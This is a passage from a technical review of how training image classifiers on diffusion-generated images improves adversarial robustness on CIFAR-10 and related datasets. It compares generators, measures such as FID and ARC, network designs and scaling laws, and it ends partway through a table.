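Apart from the Gaussian fit, Gowal and colleagues compared four generators. VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, which learns to turn random codes into images. BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images while another tries to tell them from real ones. DDPM is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it a little at a time. Gowal and colleagues also filtered the images from VDVAE and BigGAN. The classifier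 scored five million of them, and only the 100,000 best in each class went into training.

The usual measure of a generator is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It compares features of the images instead of their pixels. An image classifier called Inception turns each real and each generated image into 2,048 numbers that describe its content. FID then treats each set of features as a Gaussian cloud, with averages m₁ and m₂ and covariance matrices C₁ and C₂, and computes the distance between the clouds:

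FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + trace( C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½ )

With only one feature, this reduces to the squared difference of the averages plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If real images have an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and generated images have 1.1 and 0.3, the distance is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Most of it comes from the generated images varying too little. A lower FID is better, but a generator that returned its training images would get an almost perfect score without adding any new images.

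Gowal and colleagues therefore added two measures based on nearest neighbours. They took 10,000 images each from the training set, the test set and the generator, and reduced their Inception features to 100 coordinates. For complementarity, they found the nearest neighbour of each generated image among all the other images and recorded which set that neighbour came from. Ideally, a third of the neighbours come from each set. Too many come from the training set if the generator copies training images, and too many are other generated images if its output is unrealistic or repetitive. For coverage, they found the nearest test image to each generated image and counted the different test images found this way. The real training set covers 52.27% of the test set by this measure.

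The table gives these measures and the best robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 trained on each set. It also includes *mixup*, which blends pairs of training images and is not a generator.

| Source of images | Nearest neighbour in training set | In test set | Among its own images | Test images covered | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *mixup* | 90.34% | 3.91% | 5.75% | 45.61% | 7.71 | – |
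| Gaussian fit | 0.13% | 0.22% | 99.65% | 12.24% | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 11.97% | 12.14% | 75.89% | 33.76% | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 14.97% | 14.81% | 70.22% | 39.06% | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 44.65% | 48.29% | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 29.29% | 29.17% | 41.54% | 49.10% | 3.15 | 60.73% |

StyleGAN2 has the best FID, but training on DDPM images gave 2.56 points more robust accuracy. The nearest-neighbour measures rank the models in the order of their robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues suggested that StyleGAN2 slightly memorized its training set, because more of its images lie near training images than near test images. This is weak evidence, since the difference is 91 images out of 10,000 and chance would often produce a gap that large. The differences in coverage are also small, so these measures do not really explain why DDPM did so much better.

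The evidence about the weaker generators is more convincing. A network trained only on BigGAN images correctly classified about 95% of new BigGAN images under attack, but only 43.34% of real test images. For DDPM, the gap was less than six points. BigGAN's images are evidently too easy and too similar. The generators ranked differently on clean accuracy, which improved by at most 3.45 points with StyleGAN2 images and 2.05 with DDPM images, so the best generator for robustness is not necessarily the best for clean accuracy.

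Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) had made a similar count with features from another network in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, a preprint that later became two papers. Of 10,000 real pictures from Tiny Images, 30.1% had their nearest neighbour in the training set and 29.2% in the test set. For DDPM's images, the shares were 21.8% and 20.2%. By this measure, DDPM's images came closest to real extra photographs but did not equal them, and only DDPM's images prevented robust overfitting.

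### The results on four datasets

Gowal and colleagues used DDPM for their main results. All figures are for l-infinity at 8/255 except the row marked l2, which is at 128/255.

| Dataset | Network and generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy without generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, 100 million | 87.35% | 58.50% | 50.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10, 1 million | 85.97% | 60.73% | 54.44% |
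| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10, 100 million | 87.50% | 63.38% | 54.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-70-16, 1 million | 86.94% | 63.58% | 57.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-70-16, 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% | 57.14% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | WRN-70-16, 1 million | 90.83% | 78.31% | 74.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16, 1 million | 60.46% | 33.49% | 30.03% |
| SVHN | WRN-28-10, 1 million | 94.15% | 60.90% | 56.83% |
| TinyImageNet | WRN-28-10, from an ImageNet generator | 60.95% | 26.66% | 21.56% |

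The ResNet-18 trained with generated images was more robust than a WRN-70-16 trained without them, even though the WRN-70-16 has about 24 times as many parameters. The largest network trained with generated images reached 66.10% robust accuracy, matching the best earlier network trained with extra real images, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 88.7% compared with 91.1%.

The effect of going from one million to 100 million generated images is harder to isolate. Robust accuracy rose by about 2.5 points on both wide networks, but the runs with 100 million images also lasted 2,000 epochs instead of 400, and the longer training may account for part of the gain. A 2,000-epoch run processes 100 million images in total, so it used most generated images once or not at all, and repetition was no longer a limit.

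The TinyImageNet result should be read differently because the generated images carried information from outside the training set. TinyImageNet has 200 of ImageNet's classes, but its generator was trained on all of ImageNet. The gain on full ImageNet was much smaller. For CIFAR-100 and SVHN, Gowal and colleagues trained new generators on each dataset's training set alone.

They also checked whether the gains came from gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks fail because the network's gradients are uninformative. An attack that uses no gradients found no additional adversarial examples on their networks, which suggests that masking did not cause the gains.

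### Altered images and averaged weights

Rice and colleagues had found that stronger ways of altering training images did no better than early stopping. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), the other paper that came out of the preprint, found that several of these alterations do help when the trainer also averages the network's weights. The most useful was CutMix, which pastes a patch from one training image into another.

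Without weight averaging, CutMix reached about the same peak robust accuracy as the usual padding and cropping. After the peak, robust accuracy stayed level with CutMix but declined with padding and cropping. Averaging weights over this period therefore combines many equally good versions of the network when training with CutMix, instead of mixing in worse ones as it does with padding and cropping.

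Combining equally good versions of a model helps only if they make different mistakes. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three snapshots from a single training run that had nearly the same robust accuracy. On average, each snapshot got 888 of the 10,000 test images wrong that the other two got right. They also varied the length of the weight average. A longer average always helped with CutMix. With padding and cropping, robust accuracy was highest at τ = 0.9925 and fell when the average reached further back.

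On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CutMix with weight averaging raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 54.44% to 57.50% and of a WRN-70-16 from 57.17% to 60.07%, without any new images. On CIFAR-100, a WRN-70-16 reached 32.43% under AutoAttack, about one percentage point less than with a million generated images. The gain on SVHN was half a point. House-number photographs often contain several digits, so a pasted patch can easily make the label ambiguous.

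Combining CutMix with generated images gave mixed results in the preprint. With a million DDPM images, CutMix raised the WRN-70-16 from 63.58% to 64.20% but left the WRN-28-10 at 60.73%. The larger network gained more under the l2 budget, rising from 78.31% to 80.38%. With 500,000 real Tiny Images, CutMix raised the larger network by 0.7 points and lowered the smaller one by a point. Rebuffi and colleagues suggested that a smaller network lacks the capacity to use the variety from both CutMix and the extra data. CutMix is therefore partly a substitute for extra data, and it helps most when no extra data is used.

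### How robustness carries over from generated to real images

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) independently reached the same main result in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*. They too trained on a mixture of original and generated images and found DDPM to be the best generator. They added a mathematical bound on how much robustness can be lost in going from generated to real images.

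Their measure of robustness, Rob(h, D), is the average distance from an image in the distribution D to the nearest image that the classifier h gets wrong. For real images D and generated images D′ with the same class frequencies, they proved that

| Rob(h, D′) − Rob(h, D) | ≤ W(D, D′)

Here W is the conditional Wasserstein distance. To compute it, one pairs the real images of each class with generated images of the same class so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible, and then averages over the classes. In the proof, if a generated image is at distance a from its real partner and at distance b from its nearest error, then that error is at most a + b from the real image. The real image's nearest error is therefore at most a + b away, and swapping the two images in the argument shows that it is at least b − a away. The two images' distances to their nearest errors thus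 differ by at most a, and averaging over all pairs gives the bound.

The bound holds for every classifier, and for any given classifier some distributions reach it exactly. It has limited practical value because it is informative only when W is small compared with the changes an attacker can make, and W is hard to estimate from image samples. Sehwag and colleagues checked the bound on Gaussian data in 128 dimensions, where a closely related distance has an exact formula.

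For images, they proposed a substitute called ARC. They train a network to tell generated images from real ones while an attacker changes both. Without the attacker, a ResNet-18 was right 98.3% of the time on DDPM images and 99.9% of the time on StyleGAN images, so its accuracy hardly separates good generators from bad ones. Under attack, accuracy drops towards 50% as the attacker's budget grows, and it drops sooner when the generated images are closer to the real ones. ARC is the area between this accuracy curve and the 50% line, so lower is better.

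The comparison of ARC with FID used a million images from each of seven generators, of which only DDPM is a diffusion model. For each generator, a ResNet-18 was trained on the generated images alone and tested for robust accuracy on real CIFAR-10 test images.

| Source of training images | Robust accuracy | FID | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 original images | 48.7% | – | – |
| DDPM | 53.1% | 3.17 | 0.06 |
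| StyleGAN | 45.0% | 2.92 | 0.32 |
| WGAN-ALP | 43.5% | 12.96 | 1.09 |
| E2GAN | 39.6% | 11.26 | 1.19 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 33.7% | 4.30 | 1.30 |
| NDA | 33.4% | 12.61 | 1.43 |
| DiffBigGAN | 32.4% | 4.61 | 1.55 |

ARC ranks all seven generators correctly, while FID ranks them poorly. WGAN-ALP has three times the FID of DiffCrBigGAN, yet its images gave almost ten points more robust accuracy. Sehwag and colleagues also proved that W is at least four times ARC, so a large ARC proves that two distributions are far apart. A small ARC does not prove that they are close, so the inequality cannot show that a generator is good. The case for ARC therefore depends on this one ranking of seven generators on one dataset.

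In the full method, with ten million DDPM images, a ResNet-18 reached 55.7% under AutoAttack and a WRN-34-10 reached 60.6%, compared with published TRADES figures of 48.7% and 53.1%. Some of the WRN-34-10's 7.5-point gain may come from the training recipe, since Rebuffi and colleagues got 55.1% from the same architecture with weight averaging and no extra images. StyleGAN images lowered the WRN-34-10 to 52.5%, whereas StyleGAN2 images had helped in Gowal and colleagues' experiments. This may be because Gowal and colleagues tuned the mixing factor for each generator, while Sehwag and colleagues used a weight of 0.4 on the original images, a value they had chosen using DDPM images.

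The same networks that compute ARC can also score individual images. In a test with six million DDPM images, training on the 10% that scored as most real under attack gave up to four percentage points more robust accuracy than training on the 10% that scored as least real. But picking the best 10 million out of 15 million images, instead of a random 10 million, added only 0.1 to 0.7 points, apparently because most DDPM images are already good enough.

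Perhaps the most valuable result from Sehwag and colleagues is the improvement in certified accuracy, because a weak attack cannot explain it. They used randomized smoothing, in which a classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and the most common label becomes the prediction. A large enough majority guarantees, with high statistical confidence, that no change within a certain l2 distance can alter that prediction. At an l2 budget of 110/255, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 58.6% without extra data, 63.8% with 500,000 real images and 66.2% with ten million generated ones.

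The gain also occurs without TRADES. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) introduced DyART, which trains a network according to how its decision boundary moves. Ten million images from a newer diffusion model raised DyART's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about nine points and its clean accuracy by about eight.

Generating the images takes a good deal of computing. Sehwag and colleagues needed 23.8 hours on four graphics cards for a million CIFAR-10 images, so ten million would take about ten days and 100 million more than three months. The images need to be generated only once, since others can reuse them. Gowal and colleagues put theirs online partly so that nobody would need Tiny Images.

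### Can a generator add information?

An obvious objection is that generated images cannot add information about the world. The output of a generator trained on only 50,000 images depends on those images and on random numbers, so a million samples cannot contain any fact about horses or trucks that the training set lacks.

The objection is right for the simple two-cloud data of Schmidt and colleagues. A learner can do no better there than average its examples and use the result as an estimate of the centre. A generator fitted to the same examples would produce new points around that estimate, so averaging a million of them would only recover that estimate. Their lower bound leads to the same conclusion, since it also covers any algorithm that trains a generator as an intermediate step.

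But the bound limits what the best possible algorithm could learn from 50,000 images, and there is no reason to think that adversarial training of a wide residual network comes close to that limit. A network that correctly classifies nearly all its training images under attack, but only about half of the test images, uses its data poorly. Generated images can help it learn more from the same 50,000 images.

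One way they may do this is through the generator's built-in assumptions about images, which it needs to produce anything except copies. The Gaussian fit assumes that each class forms a single elliptical cloud. A DDPM's assumptions lie in its network design and in the task of removing noise, which researchers chose because they work well on natural images. These choices add knowledge about images in general that is not in the 50,000 files. The comparison of generators supports this explanation. VDVAE and DDPM were trained on the same training set, but their images led to 55.51% and 60.73% robust accuracy, a difference that the size of the training set cannot explain.

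Variety also matters. DDPM's images lie near test images almost as often as near training images, so they fill gaps between the originals. The network also has much less opportunity to memorize when it sees each generated image 14 times than when it sees each original 400 times. This fits the finding that DDPM images prevented robust overfitting while BigGAN and VDVAE images did not.

Some theory supports these replies. Xing, Song and Cheng analysed the pseudo-label method statistically in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2022). They found that a good generator helps greatly when the attack is strong, and that a poor one still helps to some extent, which agrees with the experiment on blurry images. Xing (2025) extended the analysis to two-layer networks in *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression*, but these networks predict numbers and are very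 different from a WRN-70-16 that classifies photographs.

New photographs improve robust accuracy more than generated images do. In the preprint by Rebuffi and colleagues, adding 500,000 real images raised robust accuracy to 63.05% for a WRN-28-10 and 65.88% for a WRN-70-16. Adding a million DDPM images gave 60.73% and 63.58%, more than two points lower in each case despite twice as many images. Gowal and colleagues closed this gap only by using 100 million generated images and training for much longer.

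## Better diffusion models and larger synthetic datasets

Up to 2022, the best CIFAR-10 networks trained without extra photographs all used images from DDPM, a 2020 diffusion model. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues kept the existing training method almost unchanged but replaced DDPM's images with images from EDM ("elucidating diffusion model"), a better model that Tero Karras and colleagues published in 2022. A WRN-70-16 then reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which was 4.6 points above the best result with DDPM images and 4.1 points above the best with extra real photographs.

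### How EDM makes and labels its images

At each denoising step, a diffusion model estimates which direction leads to a cleaner image. The simplest procedure, Euler's method, moves in a straight line along that direction, so it leaves the true path wherever that path curves. EDM uses Heun's method, which takes a trial step, estimates the direction again at the far end, and moves along the average of the two directions. Each step takes about twice as much computation, but about 20 steps are enough. EDM's FID on CIFAR-10 is 1.97, compared with 3.17 for DDPM, although the images look equally good.

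Wang and colleagues compared three sampling procedures on the same diffusion network, using about the same computing time for each. A WRN-28-10 trained with images from Euler's method, which had an FID of 10.06, reached 60.53% robust accuracy. Heun's method with EDM's step spacing improved the FID to 4.03 and robust accuracy to 61.29%. EDM's remaining adjustments improved them to 2.98 and 61.46%.

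Wang and colleagues also changed how the synthetic images were labelled. DDPM had generated images without a specified class, and a separate classifier then gave each one a pseudo-label. Wang and colleagues used a class-conditional version of EDM, which takes the class as an input, and labelled each image with the class used to generate it. With a million images and 20 sampling steps, a WRN-28-10 reached 63.35% robust accuracy with class-conditional generation, compared with 62.45% with unconditional generation and pseudo-labels. Clean accuracy was also higher, at 91.12% compared with 89.76%.

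Class-conditional images also have a slightly better FID, but that does not fully explain the gain, and the labels themselves probably helped. With only ten sampling steps, the class-conditional images had a worse FID than the unconditional images (2.48 versus 1.96) but still gave higher robust accuracy, at 62.81%.

To make the smallest of the main datasets, which has one million images, Wang and colleagues generated five million, scored them with an ordinary WRN-28-10 classifier and kept the best 20% of each class. They did not filter the larger datasets, so the one-million and five-million sets differ in selection as well as size.

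### Results with EDM images

The table's last column gives the best earlier result for the same network with generated images. The budget is 8/255 in l-infinity, except in the row marked l2, where it is 128/255.

| Dataset | Network | Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% | 63.4% |
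| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 66.1% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 95.54% | 84.86% | 80.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 75.22% | 42.67% | 34.6% |
| SVHN | WRN-28-10 | 50 million | 1,600 | 95.56% | 64.01% | 61.1% |

The WRN-28-10 in the first row matched a network that Gowal and colleagues trained with 100 times as many DDPM images for five times as long. The largest gain was eight points on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 original images per class.

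On TinyImageNet, Wang and colleagues separated the effect of a better generator from the effect of outside data. Synthetic images from an EDM trained only on TinyImageNet raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 21.56% to 23.40%. Using an EDM trained on all of ImageNet instead raised it to 31.30%. Most of the larger gain therefore came from photographs outside the original training set.

Generating the images and training on them took a lot of compute. Five million images took about 11 hours to generate on four A100 graphics cards, so 50 million would take about four and a half days. Training the WRN-70-16 for 2,000 epochs would take about two weeks on eight A100s, at the reported ten minutes per epoch.

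### More images or longer training

Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs on image sets of different sizes to see how the number of images affects robustness. They picked the best epoch using a small validation set and compared the network from that epoch with the one from the last epoch.

| Generated images | Robust accuracy at the best epoch | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
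| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 20 million | 64.27% | 64.16% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting lowered robust accuracy by nine points when training used no generated images, but no longer occurred with 500,000. Increasing the number of generated images a hundredfold, from 500,000 to 50 million, raised robust accuracy by less than two points. Wang and colleagues concluded that a WRN-28-10 is too small to make use of so many images.

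Another explanation is the length of the run. A 400-epoch run processes only 20 million images, of which 70%, or 14 million, are generated. The network therefore cannot see every image in a generated set of 20 million, let alone 50 million, so the last two rows of the table describe almost the same experiment. Their quarter-point difference is about what chance would produce, since robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.12 points across five repeated runs.

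Longer training runs by Wang and colleagues support this explanation. The next table shows their results for a WRN-28-10 at three training lengths. The longer runs also used larger batches, so only figures in the same row are directly comparable.

| Epochs and batch size | 1 million images | 5 million | 20 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400, batches of 512 | 63.35% | 64.05% | 64.27% | 64.53% |
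| 800, batches of 1,024 | 63.96% | 65.40% | – | – |
| 1,600, batches of 2,048 | – | 66.34% | 67.14% | 67.17% |

Going from one to five million images added 0.7 points in the shortest run and 1.4 points when training lasted twice as long. Going from five to 20 million added 0.2 points at 400 epochs and 0.8 at 1,600. At 1,600 epochs, the network processes each image about 13 times if the set has five million images, but only about three times if it has 20 million. Even with that much training, 50 million images did no better than 20 million.

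The improvement from 63.35% to 67.31% on the WRN-28-10 came from combining more images with longer training. With 20 million images and batches of 2,048, robust accuracy was 63.7% after 400 epochs and 67.3% after 2,400. On the original images alone, however, doubling the run from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best robust accuracy from 54.6% to 53.1%. Larger batches also helped, with an increase from 128 to 2,048 adding 1.6 points in a test with five million images.

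Some older techniques helped less, or not at all, once generated images were plentiful. CutMix had raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 by three points without new images, but lowered it from 63.35% to 62.81% when Wang and colleagues used it with a million EDM images. None of the four other augmentation methods they tried did better than the usual padding and cropping. The weight β in TRADES also mattered less than before. Raising it from 2 to 5 added only one point of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points.

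### Other networks on the same 50 million images

Wang and colleagues released their images, and several later papers used the same 50 million for training. Those papers' improvements over 70.69% robust accuracy therefore cannot come from better data.

In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) used ImageNet to develop rules for designing robust convolutional networks, then applied the rules to CIFAR-10. They recommend making a network deeper relative to its width than common designs, with smooth activation functions and first layers that use overlapping filters and shrink the image gradually. They also recommend squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which average each channel of features over the whole image and use the averages to weight the channels. Earlier work had found that these blocks lower robustness on CIFAR-10. Peng and colleagues found that the effect depends on how much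 the block compresses the averages, and that only very strong compression made a wide residual network less robust than it was without the blocks.

In one comparison, these changes raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-10 from 65.02% to 66.33%. With the 50 million EDM images, the redesigned network reached 71.07%, only 0.38 points above the ordinary WRN-70-16.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) used a vision transformer (ViT) instead of a convolutional network in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. A ViT cuts the image into patches and repeatedly updates its description of each patch using information from all the others. Their ViT-B/2 uses patches of 2 by 2 pixels, so a CIFAR image becomes 256 patches. It has 85 million parameters, about a third as many as a WRN-70-16. Transformers had a reputation for needing more data than small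 datasets contain, and Wu and colleagues expected generated images to supply the rest.

| Network, all with the same 50 million images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Redesigned WRN-70-16 | 2,000 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 (302 million parameters) | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
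| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The paper's title slightly overstates the like-for-like result. At 2,000 epochs, ViT-B/2 led the ordinary WRN-70-16 by 0.62 points, but Wu and colleagues had chosen ViT-B/2's settings by comparing results on the test images. With the β and label smoothing (a slight softening of the training labels) that Wang and colleagues had used, ViT-B/2 reached 71.07% and led by 0.38 points. That is still a good result for a network with far fewer parameters and a little over half the computation per image. The optimizer does not explain it, because although the transformer needed one called Lion, switching a WRN-28-10 to Lion changed its robust accuracy by only 0.1 points.

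The final row's much larger lead comes mostly from longer training. Training ViT-L/2 for five times as many epochs raised its score by 2.8 points, and Wu and colleagues did not train a WRN-70-16 for 10,000 epochs to compare. The gain also shows that a network can keep learning from the 50 million images beyond 2,000 epochs, even when it processes each one about eight times.

### Aligning a classifier with the diffusion model

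*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compares two changes to the training loss. The first, from *Decoupled Kullback–Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui et al., 2024), modifies the divergence that TRADES uses to penalize unstable predictions. With 20 million EDM images, this loss raised a WRN-28-10's robust accuracy from 67.31% to 67.75% and lowered its clean accuracy by 0.3 points.

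The second change is Huang and colleagues' own, and it makes use of the diffusion model's internal features as well as its images. To remove noise from a picture of a horse, a diffusion network has to recognize something of the horse despite the noise. Huang and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on these features and found it more resistant to very small attacks than an ordinary network, though far from competitive at the standard budget. They therefore used the features as a target for adversarial training:

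L = L_AT − λ · cos( g(h(x′)), d(xₜ) )

L_AT is the usual adversarial loss, here TRADES. The classifier computes features h(x′) from the attacked image x′. The diffusion model computes features d(xₜ) from the original image with a little random noise added, along with the correct label. The two sets of features have different forms, so a small three-layer network g maps the first to the form of the second. The cosine similarity between g's output and d(xₜ) is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, so training lowers the loss by aligning them. The weight λ was 1.2.

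Training updates the classifier and g but not the diffusion model. After training, the classifier runs without either of the other networks, so prediction takes no additional compute. The extra features lengthened training on CIFAR-10 by about 4%.

With the 50 million images and 2,000 epochs, alignment raised ViT-B/2 from 71.31% to 72.03% robust accuracy and from 94.35% to 95.13% clean accuracy. The aligned figures are averages over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.18 for robust accuracy, while the baseline is the single published run. The gain looks real but modest compared with the 1.2 points added by training the same transformer for three times as long. Alignment also helped against attacks not used in training. Under an l2 budget of 0.5, the robust accuracy of the same ViT-B/2 rose from 72.00% to 73.68%.

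On the wide residual networks, alignment helped less as the number of generated images grew. It added 2.4 points to a WRN-34-10 trained without generated images, 0.7 points to a WRN-28-10 trained with one million, and 0.55 points with 20 million. The diffusion model's features and its images may therefore provide some of the same information. However, a ViT-B/2 trained for 500 epochs with 20 million images gained 1.3 points.

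Huang and colleagues tested whether any network trained on noisy images would serve as a target by training the same kind of encoder to classify noisy CIFAR-10 images instead of removing the noise. Its features were about as good for classification as the diffusion model's. But a WRN-28-10 trained with a million generated images reached only 62.62% when aligned to these features, compared with 64.09% when aligned to diffusion features and 63.35% with no alignment. Huang and colleagues concluded that the generative objective is essential. The experiment supports this, but the classification encoder was trained on a single level of noise, while a diffusion model learns from many, and that difference may also matter.

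Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model trained on a huge collection of outside images, was a weaker target than the small EDM trained only on CIFAR-10. It gave 63.60%, barely above the baseline, so the benefit does not seem to come from training the diffusion model on more images.

### Which property of the images matters

Wang and colleagues attribute the success of EDM images to how closely they match real ones, as measured by FID. Their main evidence is an experiment that varied only the number of sampling steps. With five steps, class-conditional images had an FID of 35.5 and gave 57.8% robust accuracy. Ten steps gave an FID of 2.5 and 62.8% robust accuracy, and 20 steps gave 1.8 and 63.35%. Beyond 20 steps, FID got slightly worse, and robust accuracy fell to 63.0% at 40 steps.

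This shows that very poor images help less than good ones. It is weaker evidence about differences among good generators, because robust accuracy varied by only 0.3 points between 15 and 40 steps. The same improvement in FID also doesn't always bring the same gain. EDM's FID was about 3.5 lower than DDPM's on both CIFAR-100 and SVHN, but with a million images, a WRN-28-10 gained 3.6 points on CIFAR-100 and only 0.8 on SVHN.

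FID also cannot separate fidelity from diversity, since the score worsens both when images look wrong and when they vary too little. Gowal and colleagues had ranked generators by how well their images covered the test set, and that ranking predicted robust accuracy better than FID did. Diversity probably also explains much of the effect of the number of images. A larger set from the same generator is no more realistic than a smaller one, but it lets a network train for longer while repeating each image fewer times. This would explain why extra images did so little in short runs.

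Published records are a poor guide here because they usually come from changing several things at once. Wu and colleagues attribute a later result of 73.71% by Bartoldson and colleagues to an FID of 1.65 and 300 million distinct images, but that network was also larger than a WRN-70-16 and was trained for 10,000 epochs.

Huang and colleagues doubt that image quality is the most important factor and point to a finding by Kai Hu and colleagues (2024) that diffusion images are easier to classify than real ones. Their own evidence is indirect. They measured how many directions in its feature space a network needs to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. Adding generated images reduced the number from 14 to 11, as one might expect if the images present each class in a simpler form. They offer this only as an idea for further research.

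Wang and colleagues reported a result that seems to contradict this finding but is compatible with it. Accuracy on the training images fell as they added more generated ones, which they took as a sign that some generated images are hard to classify under attack. But a network memorizes 50,000 images much more easily than 50 million, so its training accuracy would fall even if the new images were no harder than the old ones.

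Being easy to classify cannot be enough by itself, because BigGAN's images were easy too, yet the robustness that networks learned from them carried over poorly to real images. Easy images might still help if they are also varied, because clear examples place fewer conflicting constraints on the network near the boundary between classes. A direct test would use a single generator, keep the number of images fixed and vary only how confidently a classifier labels them. Wang and colleagues came close when they kept the top-scoring million out of five million images, but they did not report results for an unfiltered million.

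Research on ordinary training has moved towards choosing images by their usefulness to the network. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) proposes generating new images only for the part of the training set that a network learns slowly. Its method, TADA, adds noise to a real image from that part and removes the noise with a diffusion model, producing a similar but distinct image. *Let Training Guide Selection* (2026) introduces FROST, which uses gradients from real examples to select synthetic ones during training, and reports higher accuracy with fewer synthetic examples. Both methods aim to improve ordinary accuracy, and images that help with that may not help under attack. In adversarial training, Sehwag and colleagues earlier gained less than a point by selecting the most realistic DDPM images.

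## Scaling laws and the predicted ceiling on robust accuracy

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's performance from one or more of three quantities: network size, training data and computation. It helps to separate their effects, since all three usually change together from one record-setting network to the next. Computation is usually measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single floating-point addition or multiplication.

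Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, fitted a law that uses computation alone. They trained 320 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 at sizes from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16. They also varied the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps and the length of training, and trained some networks with a million of Gowal and colleagues' generated images. They then sorted the runs into 19 ranges of compute, took the best AutoAttack accuracy in each range and fitted

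accuracy = C · FLOPs^0.01

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which would raise a network's accuracy from 60% to about 61.4%. Carbon emissions rose almost in proportion to compute. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that scaling compute is neither an effective nor an efficient way to make networks robust.

The exponent reported by Debenedetti and colleagues probably understates how much compute helps when the data grows with it. They used no more than a million generated images for any network, and they found that accuracy scaled better with generated images than without. Their best network reached only 60.14%, when Wang and colleagues had already reached 70.69% with 50 million images. They also could not reproduce the 63.58% that Gowal and colleagues had reported for a WRN-70-16 with a million generated images. They got 59.92% with the same recipe,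 even after carefully checking their code and settings, and took this as a sign that such recipes depend on small details. Their formula also has no upper limit, so it cannot show whether robust accuracy levels off.

### A law with a term for image quality

Bartoldson and colleagues used a richer formula and far more data. Starting from Wang and colleagues' recipe, they trained eight wide residual networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters. The training images came from seven synthetic sources. Five used EDM with different numbers of sampling steps, one used PFGM++, a relative of diffusion models, and one used DG (discriminator guidance), in which a second network steers the diffusion model towards more realistic images. FID ranged from 35.54 for EDM with five steps to 1.65 for DG.

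Each training set had between 5 million and 100 million images, or at most 30 million for three of the EDM sources. The networks were trained only on generated images, with no original CIFAR-10 images, and with rare exceptions each image was used only once. More images therefore meant longer training, so the law cannot separate the effect of new images from the effect of extra training steps.

The fitted law is

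L = A / N^α + B′ / D^β + E′

with B′ = B · (1 + FID)^ζ and E′ = E · (1 + FID)^ε

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and L is the TRADES loss on CIFAR-10 test images under a 40-step PGD attack. The first term shrinks towards zero as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. E′ is the floor, the loss that remains however large both become. The constants are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28. Worse images raise the floor because ε is positive. They also shrink the second term because ζ is negative, so adding more of them lowers the loss by less.

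A straight line fitted to the same kind of runs converts loss into accuracy:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

For example, take a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters, trained on 100 million DG images. The three terms are

6.69 / 267,000,000^0.24 = 0.064

9.89 × 2.65^(−0.28) / 100,000,000^0.23 = 0.109

0.48 × 2.65^0.16 = 0.561

They add up to a loss of 0.733, which corresponds to 70.8% accuracy. AutoAttack gives accuracies about one point lower than this PGD attack does. The table repeats the calculation for some changes to this example.

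| Change to the example | Network term | Image term | Floor | Loss | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.064 | 0.109 | 0.561 | 0.733 | 70.8% |
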